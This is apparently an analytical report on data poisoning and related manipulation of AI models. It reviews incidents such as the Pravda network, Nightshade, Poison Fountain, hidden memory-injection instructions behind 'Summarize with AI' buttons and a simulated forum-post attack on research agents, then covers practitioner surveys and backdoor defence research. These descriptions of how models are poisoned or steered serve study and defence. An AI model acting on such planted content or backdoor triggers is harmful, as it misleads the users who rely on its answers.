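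That secrecy also makes an attacker's work harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that developers who publish their sources and filters let attackers practise against them, although the failed attempts to improve the comments suggest that practice may not help much. Its authors are more worried about languages with little text online, where the same number of planted pages would make up a larger share of the training data. They suggest that developers remove comments when they extract text from a page, which would keep out poisoned comments without anyone having to identify them. Developers would lose some genuine discussion, and an outsider could still publish whole pages.

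## Recorded incidents and attempts

This section covers what people have tried in practice, rather than what laboratory results suggest an attacker might achieve. People use the word "poisoning" loosely, so it helps to ask of each case whether someone altered training data, whether they did it deliberately, and whether anyone has shown that a model in public use changed as a result.

| Case | Training data altered? | Deliberate? | Change in a deployed model shown? |
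|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Disputed | Yes, according to Microsoft | Its posts changed, but the mechanism is unclear |
| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites (since 2022) | Its pages are in a web archive that developers use | Probably | No; chatbots seem to have found the pages through search |
| Nightshade, a program that artists apply to their pictures (2024) | Artists alter pictures, but their use in training is uncertain | Yes | Its makers tested their own copies of image generators |
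| Poison Fountain, a protest against AI companies (2026) | Unknown | Yes, openly | Apparently nobody has published a measurement |
| Hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons (2026) | No | Yes | No; they target an assistant's stored memories |
| Cornell test of short user posts (2026) | No | A simulation | No; only the answers of test systems changed |

A confirmed poisoning would need a yes in all three columns, and none of these cases has one.

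### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an experimental chatbot that would learn from the people it talked to. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic remarks, and the company took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft research executive Peter Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in the chatbot.

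Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people suspected a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay say whatever a user typed. They believed Tay also added the phrases to its vocabulary.

Whether Tay was poisoned depends on whether it learned from users' insults or only repeated them on request, which would not have changed the chatbot. If Tay went on to use the insults with other people, users had altered the data it learned from, which is how Cinà and colleagues understood the case. Even then, Tay might have stored the phrases separately, without any change to its weights. Microsoft could have settled the question but did not, so "poisoning" is a reasonable guess rather than an established fact.

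Tay is a poor guide to the risk for today's language models. It took in remarks from the public while it was running, so its attackers saw results within hours and could adjust what they typed. Someone who writes a web page to influence a modern model gets no such feedback.

### The Pravda network

A group of websites called Pravda is the strongest candidate for a deliberate attempt to poison language models. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Crimea.

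In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 150 domains in the network, aimed at 49 countries. It also repeated the widely quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, extrapolated that figure after finding that part of the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The non-profit thinks the true number is higher, because its sample left out some of the busiest sites.

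Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles might be intended for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that large language models will repeat it.

Nobody has published an instruction or a confession from the people who run the network, so their purpose is an inference. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project wrote cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on online influence operations, was surer. It judged in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network was "almost certainly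 intended" to shape the answers of certain models. NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan was describing a strategy for spreading Russian narratives, and NewsGuard did not identify him as one of the network's operators. The inference is still a good one, since it is hard to see why anyone would publish 10,000 articles a day for so few readers, although a contractor paid by the article would do much the same.

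#### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, its staff gave every chatbot three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither.

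The headline figure is weak evidence of where the chatbots got the claims. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to false Pravda stories, and a few of those correctly called the claim false. At least 95 of the answers that repeated a claim therefore had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. But because the network mostly copies other outlets, a chatbot could have picked up a claim elsewhere.

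NewsGuard's audit is evidence of retrieval poisoning, because the chatbots that cited Pravda had almost certainly looked it up. Four of the chatbots stated as fact that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and one cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, and no developer trains and releases a model that quickly. NewsGuard also wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", although it warned about training data as well.

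Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in their audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, carried out on 22 April 2025. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

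The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from prompts borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 from prompts the researchers wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Their prompts on well-known, widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

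Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, for using some obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules did count an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". These differences probably explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent, though the two groups also tested different chatbots and claims. Alyukov and colleagues' own study was limited because its 416 answers covered only 13 questions, and they called it preliminary.

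Their evidence is persuasive about how often ordinary users see Pravda material, but less so about grooming. Flooding the web with pages should work best on subjects nobody else has written about, so a propagandist could be exploiting these data voids on purpose. The researchers concede that they cannot rule this out, but they argue that a network looking for gaps would concentrate on neglected topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. An article on the national-security website Lawfare is closer to NewsGuard's position. It blames some false answers on laundered stories that end up in search results and others on direct attempts to corrupt the AI systems.

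A small later test fits the data-void explanation. A commentator for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, including the one about the burning effigy. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checks were available by then, though the companies may also have improved their chatbots or blocked the network.

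Neither audit distinguished what a chatbot had looked up from what it had learned in training, which is the larger limitation of both for assessing data poisoning.

#### Has Pravda reached training data?

DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive for the network. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect in bulk.

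Each of the archive's monthly crawls covers about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. But Alber and colleagues thought an attacker would need the same number of articles to spread vaccine misinformation through a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because Pravda's pages cover many subjects and a developer's filters would remove some of them, but it suggests that the network is big enough to take seriously.

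DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Instead, it tested the model on older propaganda by entering the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model continued with the rest.

The results were uneven:

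- The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media. Their sites load text only when a browser runs a script, so the crawler had saved empty pages. But the model did complete some press releases linked to the group, which were in plain text.

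DFRLab concluded that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in that the archive contains propaganda and at least one article got into a model. But RT wrote its article for human readers, so it counts as data poisoning only if someone also placed it in the archive to change a model. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine. The failure with Reliable Russian News matters as much as the success with RT, because it shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no detectable trace.

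At least one developer has taken precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, and believed they were the first to do so. NewsGuard had warned that blocking the known domains would not be enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and its stories also appear on the sites it copies. Filtering by topic partly addresses this problem, but also removes some legitimate writing on the same topics.

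### Artists and protesters

In January 2024, Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists who object to AI companies using their work. It alters pictures in ways that a person would hardly notice but that mislead an image generator trained on them. A generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the group's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the response to one such request in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open image generator.

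Anyone who uses Nightshade alters data on purpose, but it is harder to establish whether the altered pictures have affected a commercial model. Artists downloaded the program in large numbers, but the downloads don't show how many altered pictures they posted or whether a developer trained on any. Zhao's group controlled both in its experiments by training copies of image generators on pictures it had prepared. Nightshade might also succeed without damaging a commercial model. The group wanted to discourage developers from ignoring artists' wishes, and a developer who leaves out their pictures for fear of the program is doing what those artists asked.

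Poison Fountain, a project with a more hostile aim that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism repeated a claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The claim comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site, and who also said they worked for such a company.

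The Register's story *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says the October 2025 experiment with 250 documents inspired the project by showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". This misreads the experiment, in which the documents planted a backdoor but left the models' ordinary writing intact. Halder and colleagues' results suggest that general damage depends on the share of data that is poisoned. If so, a volunteer project would need to poison an enormous amount of data to do such damage to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

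The project is also public, so developers can visit the same links, see what it serves and remove anything similar. The first press reports appeared about a week after the launch, too early for any model to have trained on the material, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect since. So far, Poison Fountain is good evidence only that some people want to poison commercial models.

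### Attacks on what assistants read and remember

The best-documented manipulation of deployed AI services left training data alone.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were hiding instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant and gives it a request that the website's owner wrote. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations, so an assistant that saves the instruction may still favour the company weeks later.

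Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. They looked only at links in email traffic, so there were probably more. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one business sold security products.

The practice, which Microsoft called "AI Recommendation Poisoning", is a form of prompt injection. It affects only one user's account, and that user can delete the entry. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no figure for how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed. The report's example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract based on manipulated advice is hypothetical. Microsoft said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported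 in its own product, Copilot.

#### Thirteen words on a forum

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The Cornell Tech researchers first released the work in May 2026, and Indicator, a publication about online deception, hosted a demonstration by Triedman in July. They had noticed that these systems keep returning to the same few pages on a subject, however the user words the question. Many of those pages are on sites such as Reddit, where anyone can post.

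Researchers tested three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 subjects, including restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending a nonexistent product or business to the short extract from one popular page, so nothing was posted on the real web.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
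|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, counting only runs where the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The usually quoted range, 38 to 51 per cent, comes from the last row. Across all questions, the attack worked 22 to 37 per cent of the time, which is still a lot for one sentence on one page. Success depended heavily on the subject. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in most reports when the search returned the altered page, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in none of STORM's reports and in at most 30 per cent of those from the other systems.

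404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* applied the finding to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The Cornell researchers had not attacked either company's products, because that would have meant posting false material on the public web. They instead checked which sources the companies' research tools cite. Sites with user posts supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's tool but only 0.4 per cent (3 of 748) from OpenAI's, so the same trick might work far better on Google's. The simulation also assumed that the added words would stay online, whereas a real forum's moderators might delete them.

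After an early version of the study came out, moderators of forums about medical supplements said they were finding posts meant to manipulate AI answers, and they tightened their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack with 460 questions based on posts in such forums. One of the three systems recommended a nonexistent supplement in 10 per cent of its reports.

State propaganda can get into answers in the same way. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported a test by Demos, a British think tank. Its researchers tested five companies' models in English, German and French on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. In 16.6 per cent of the answers, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate.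 Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was a sanctioned organisation. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. The models cited the organisation's articles as sources, so this too looks like retrieval poisoning.

### Rare, or unnoticed?

None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a commercial language model's training data. Either such attacks are rare or they go undetected.

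Incident databases are poorly suited to deciding between the two because they mostly collect press reports of visible harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, classifies Tay by its offensive posts and not by what caused them. Its entry on Pravda says the network is "allegedly" seeding AI models, which describes an attempt and not a result. Some entries are also unreliable. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a software-written summary for the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the attacks to over 50 companies, apparently through confusion between the 50 instructions Microsoft found and the 31 companies behind them. Neither collection would include a poisoning that was unknown outside the company affected.

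Some attacks could go unnoticed, because standard tests often miss poisoning, as the training experiments showed, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. DFRLab's researchers knew exactly which websites to look for and still could not find out whether a current model had learned from them. They needed a base model, since post-training hides memorised text, and few companies release large base models. A company that discovered a poisoned model might also prefer to retrain it without disclosing the problem.

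One argument that poisoning of training data is rare is that attackers have faster alternatives. In a story Schneier retold, a journalist invented a hot-dog championship and chatbots were repeating it within a day. An instruction hidden behind a button can work as soon as someone clicks. Poisoning a model's training data takes months, may fail at any of several filters, and gives the attacker no sign of progress, so a business that wants customers this quarter has no reason to try it. Its advantage is that the effect lasts, which would appeal mainly to a patient attacker such as a government.

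Researchers have rarely searched for poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues did and found none, which is evidence that poisoning is rare, but only for one method and two image datasets.

How much we can infer from the scarcity of reported poisonings depends on what the attacker wanted. Propaganda and hidden advertising only work if they reach the public, and journalists, researchers and rival companies question chatbots all the time. If someone had poisoned a popular model's training data so that it strongly favoured a brand or a government's version of events, there is a fair chance that somebody would have noticed the slant, even if they could not prove its cause. For attacks like these, the better explanation is that few succeed, although Pravda and Poison Fountain show that attempts are not rare.

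The lack of confirmed cases of backdoors with secret triggers is very weak evidence either way, because attackers want nobody to notice and may be waiting to use the trigger.

Researchers could settle the question about Pravda more easily than the one about backdoors. DFRLab's test needs only a large open base model whose training data runs to late 2025 or beyond. If such a model could reproduce Pravda articles, they must have passed at least one developer's filters. To learn whether the articles had also changed the views the model expresses, the developer would have to train a second copy without them and compare the two.

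## Surveys of people who build and secure AI systems

Companies may know of attacks that are missing from incident databases, so researchers have asked people who build and secure AI systems what they have seen and fear. The two most informative surveys date from 2020 and 2022, before most companies used chatbots. Their results probably apply more to systems trained for a single job, such as detecting malware, than to large language models.

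### Microsoft's interviews in 2020

The claim that companies fear poisoning more than any other attack on AI goes back to Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Eight Microsoft researchers interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. The researchers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

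| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data by querying a model) | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a certain record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on the AI supply chain | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. The paper's breakdown of the organisations by industry also adds up to 29, so the mistake may be in the number of organisations. Either way, about a third chose poisoning. Adding the votes for backdoors would bring the share to nearly half, but those votes may include some for model poisoning.

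Poisoning led model stealing by four votes among 28 organisations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so most were choosing from descriptions they had just heard and could easily have been swayed by a famous example. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay had this effect, and a financial technology company that recommended products to its customers mentioned the chatbot by name. If Kumar and colleagues are right, some of the fear of poisoning came from a case that may not have been poisoning.

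The researchers also wrote that organisations cared most about attacks that could expose private information. Their figures don't clearly support this, since model inversion and membership inference received seven votes between them.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which conflicts with its table.) Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

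That remark suggests the organisations thought the danger was remote, but the interviews also point to other reasons for doing nothing. The same 22 organisations said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits had already been tested against attacks, because large companies such as Google had released them. Some organisations rented their AI from a cloud provider and expected it to handle security.

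The sample contained no start-ups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. More than three quarters worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance. Organisations like these should be better prepared than most, so the share without protection may well have been higher among other organisations.

### A questionnaire for 139 practitioners

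Two years later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger and more careful survey. Its 139 anonymous respondents were mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists. Their organisations were in at least 26 countries, though 69 per cent were in the United States or Europe.

The questionnaire began by asking respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI, before it described any attack. Nearly everyone answered. Seven mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model stealing. Ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, came up 35 times. Problems with data, such as leaks and the difficulty of sharing sensitive records safely, came up 52 times. Some of the answers about data were as vague as "data security", so a few of these respondents may have had poisoning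 in mind.

#### What respondents had seen

The questionnaire then asked whether anyone had already got around the respondent's AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3 per cent) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe the worst case. Only five descriptions were clearly of attacks on machine learning. Three of these were of evasion, although two of the three respondents doubted it was deliberate. Six described data breaches and four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave too little detail to classify.

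The remaining two respondents described poisoning. One wrote only that someone had retrained machine-learning systems to give false outputs. The other gave a much clearer account, in which a partner company's employees were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation. They delayed or sabotaged the work, which made the models worse.

Nobody has verified either account, but the second is plausible and would not have appeared in any public database. It involved people who already had access to the data, so they did not have to get past a crawler or a filter. Two cases among 139 people may be an undercount, because respondents described only their worst incident and 17 of them had seen more than one.

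Later in the questionnaire, a few people mentioned other experiences of poisoning. One had seen it in a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems. Another described an accident that looked like poisoning. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one, and the respondent blamed a badly configured filter.

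#### What respondents expected

Among respondents, 17.2 per cent rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as high or very high, and 49.6 per cent rated it as low or very low. The rest chose the middle of the scale or did not answer. The question covered any kind of attack, so at most 17.2 per cent saw a high or very high risk of poisoning in particular.

The researchers next described several threats without naming them and asked respondents how relevant each one was to their work. They made up one threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training, to check that respondents were not agreeing with everything. A higher score in the table means respondents considered the threat more relevant.

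| Order in the questionnaire | Threat | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning that lowers performance | 2.37 |
| 2 | Evasion | 1.99 |
| 3 | Backdoor planted through training data | 1.76 |
| 4 | Invented threat | 0.26 |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 |
| 6 | Model stealing | 1.71 |

Poisoning scored highest, and Grosse and colleagues say in the main text that this confirms the 2020 result. They are more cautious in the appendix. Every respondent saw the threats in the same order, and the researchers assume that poisoning scored higher because people grew tired as they went on. The scores fit that explanation, because no real attack scored higher than an earlier one. The low score for backdoors is also odd if respondents really feared poisoned data, since the questionnaire described a backdoor planted by altering training data.

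The opening question avoids this problem because respondents answered it before they saw the list. Poisoning was also the attack named most often there, with seven mentions to three for evasion. So few mentions only weakly support the idea that poisoning was the attack on machine learning that came to mind most easily.

#### Why respondents thought poisoning relevant or irrelevant

The written explanations are more useful than the scores. Sixty-nine people explained why poisoning was relevant to their work, and 51 explained why it was not. The table lists some of the most common reasons and how often each appeared.

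| Relevant because | Irrelevant because |
|---|---|
| The respondent's particular use of AI makes it a concern (10) | Outsiders cannot reach the training data (14) |
| It would harm the model's performance (9) | The respondent's particular use of AI rules it out (9) |
| Someone might plausibly do it (5) | Nobody would be motivated to do it (8) |
| It would lead to wrong decisions (4) | People check the data (5) |
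| It would cost money (3) or introduce bias (3) | The organisation has some other defence (5) |

Another nine respondents called poisoning relevant but gave no reason. The most common reason on each side shows how much the answer depends on the system. One respondent used AI for security and said that tampering with its training data was one of the best ways for attackers to evade it. Another trained models on data from clinical studies that their own organisation ran, and thought interference with the data very unlikely.

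In the same group's later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models*, most said that others could not access their training data, which is consistent with the argument about access. But blocking outsiders would not have protected the company whose partner's employees sabotaged the labels.

The sample probably makes practitioners look more concerned than they are. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and through online communities, including one for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they did not know enough about the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. About a quarter of those who took part may have been academics with no industry experience. But academics would have had fewer chances to see a real attack, so including them may have lowered the number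 of reported incidents.

### Does knowing about security make people more worried?

In the 2022 survey, the 40 people who said they knew about adversarial machine learning gave poisoning an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.17 for the other 99. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers could not tell whether people become worried when they learn about these attacks or learn about them because they are already worried.

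In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) also concluded that people with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, whereas a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 12 professionals. It recruited them with posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for the university's alumni.

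Twelve people are too few to establish this. Only five of them had no education in security, so one person's answer changes that group's result by 20 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot generalise from such a small sample, many of whom had studied at the same university.

The figures in the paper's appendix also contradict its conclusion. The researchers measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning. Three of the five people without security education answered "extremely relevant", compared with one of the seven who had it. Unless the rows are mislabelled, the people with security education were less concerned by this measure.

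The paper also has statistical errors. For security education, it reports a probability of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a significant result. That is the probability of getting exactly this set of answers by chance. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers chose, requires adding the probabilities of all the other possible results that are no more likely, which brings the total to about 0.07. For privacy education, the paper reports 0.001, but the formula printed next to it gives about 0.18.

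The study asked one question about types of attack. Of the eight people who had worked with neural networks, five thought an attacker might poison the training data, two thought an attacker might alter the input (evasion), and one thought an attacker might extract information from the model. Poisoning ranked above evasion, as in the earlier surveys, but a sample of eight adds almost no evidence.

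### How the most feared attack can also seem unlikely

Poisoning came first in both the 2020 interviews and the 2022 questionnaire, but few people expected an attack. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the questions differed. Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect an organisation most, which is mainly a question about damage, while the 2022 question about the next 12 months was about likelihood. Someone can reasonably fear poisoning most and still think another attack is much more likely this year.

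People who manage risks usually combine the two:

expected loss = chance of an attack × damage if it happens

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company thinks it has a 1 in 200 chance of suffering a poisoning attack this year, which would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss from poisoning is $10,000. If it also has a 1 in 4 chance of a phishing attack that would cost $100,000, its expected loss from phishing is $25,000. The company could therefore name poisoning as the worst attack on its AI and still sensibly spend money on preventing phishing first.

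The explanations from 2022 divide roughly the same way. Respondents who thought poisoning relevant often described its effects, such as bad decisions or lost money, while those who thought it irrelevant mostly explained why it would not happen. Still, respondents who thought an attack on their systems more likely also tended to give poisoning a higher score.

The 2020 survey's question may also have exaggerated the fear of poisoning. Organisations had to choose one attack from a list that left out phishing, ransomware and other ordinary threats. An organisation that was only slightly worried about poisoning would still have chosen it if the other attacks on the list worried it even less.

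A low estimate of likelihood isn't strong evidence that attacks are rare. In 2020, most security engineers had no means of detecting attacks on machine learning, and poisoning through the web could take longer than the questionnaire's 12 months to reach a released model. The surveys also give little idea of how developers that train language models on the open web would have answered.

### No recent poll of researchers

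There appears to be no published poll from 2025 or 2026 in which security researchers, rather than practitioners, ranked attacks on AI systems. It is therefore unknown what share of researchers consider poisoning more serious than, for example, prompt injection, or whether the October 2025 experiment changed their minds.

The nearest equivalent is a vote among practitioners run by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In 2026 it asked roughly 29 people to score 20 candidate risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how OWASP combined these scores with records of incidents. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the project, but they wrote the analysis independently of its official release.

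For most risks, the vote counted for three quarters of the combined ranking and the incident records for one quarter. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information ranked highest. Data and model poisoning was in the next group, where the risks were too close to rank reliably against each other. Poisoning's position depended entirely on the vote, because the analysts could not estimate how many poisoning incidents their method had missed.

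Lambros and Wilson then tested how well the vote agreed with 6,639 classified incidents from public databases. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the result was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes 0, the vote and the records may agree no better than chance. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the records. The analysts suggest that successful prompt injections are less common because companies actively defend against them.

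The voters could still be right, because public databases miss incidents that companies never report, and the language models that sorted the records made many mistakes. But the analysts also warn that voters may be influenced by what they have recently read and by the previous year's list. Poisoning was already on that list and had been in the news since October, so both effects could have raised its score. It is also unclear how much weight each voter gave to damage and how much to likelihood when scoring "importance".

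Researchers and other specialists have taken part in several broader surveys, but none of these settles the matter:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate research areas. IAPS's *Expert Survey* (2025) covered 105 areas in all, and each specialist rated some of them for importance and for how much progress research could make. The highest-rated area was forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. A low rating would not mean that a danger was small, because the specialists might have thought it important but too difficult to study.
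- The AI security company Irregular worked with the research organisation RAND and others on an agenda informed by more than 20 experts. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, it ranks actions that companies and governments could take. The most cost-effective were basic ones, such as shared resources and ways of responding to incidents.
- MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about 24 broad risks, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. They put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for every one of them, even with practical precautions. Poisoning could contribute to several of these risks, so the answers can't be turned into a judgement about it.

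Without a proper poll, the main evidence of researchers' views is what they publish. Published work exaggerates concern, because people who think poisoning is unimportant rarely write papers about it.

A useful poll would not be difficult to run. It would specify the kind of system and the threat model, ask about damage and likelihood separately, and show the attacks to each person in a different order.

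## Defence research and what AI developers report doing

There is no proper poll of how seriously researchers and companies take poisoning, so the work they put into preventing it is another guide. It is a rough one because researchers also favour subjects that take few resources to study, and companies may do work they never describe in public.

### What researchers have worked on

Cinà and colleagues covered more than 100 papers from about 15 years in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the longer of their two 2022 surveys. They sorted about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, mostly for image classifiers. The first defences appeared in 2008 and 2009, soon after the first attacks. Researchers put a lot of effort into defences even though few companies had reported attacks.

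But the effort was uneven. The survey divides defences into six families and lists the attacks researchers tried each one against. The table counts those entries for two kinds of backdoor trigger. A patch is a fixed mark, such as the sticker on the stop sign. A semantic trigger is something that could appear naturally in a picture, such as sunglasses in a photo used for face recognition.

| Family | What the defender does | Tests on patches | Tests on semantic triggers |
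|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes suspicious examples before training | 6 | 0 |
| Robust training | Limits the influence of a few examples | 9 | 2 |
| Model inspection | Checks whether a finished model has a backdoor | 13 | 2 |
| Trigger reconstruction | Works out what the trigger is | 11 | 1 |
| Model repair | Prunes or retrains a model to remove a backdoor | 10 | 4 |
| Input cleaning | Finds or removes triggers in what users send | 10 | 2 |

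Some papers fit more than one family, so the 59 entries for patches come from 49 papers, and the 11 entries for semantic triggers come from nine. Only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger.

Three quarters of the entries for patches cover defences that work on a finished model. This emphasis suited the concern in 2017 that a supplier might be dishonest and the customer would have only the model to examine. It suits developers of language models less well, because they have already paid for training by the time they have a finished model to scan.

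In language models, a rare string is roughly equivalent to a patch, and a company's name in a file path is roughly equivalent to a semantic trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with agents, the file path set off the backdoor far more often than the rare string did, although the two tests were not equally hard. Researchers may therefore have done less work on the more dangerous kind of trigger.

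Fendley and colleagues believed their 2025 review was the first devoted to poisoning of language models. They grouped the published attacks by what was new about them: triggers based on a concept instead of a fixed word, poison that is hard to detect, poison that survives later training, and poison for unusual tasks. Almost all the work they found dealt with adding or replacing text. They thought researchers should also study deletion, in which an attacker removes material so that the model never learns it. Someone with access to a medical dataset might delete reports of a drug's side effects.

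Cost probably strongly influences which stage of training researchers study, since fine-tuning a small open model is far cheaper than pretraining dozens of models. Midtraining seems to have received the least attention, and even Hu and colleagues left it out.

Researchers also divide their attention between poisoning and attacks that are easier to demonstrate. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier surveys of safety in models that handle pictures as well as text. Four cover poisoning, while six cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The sample is small, but the difference is unsurprising because anyone with access to a chatbot can try a jailbreak in minutes.

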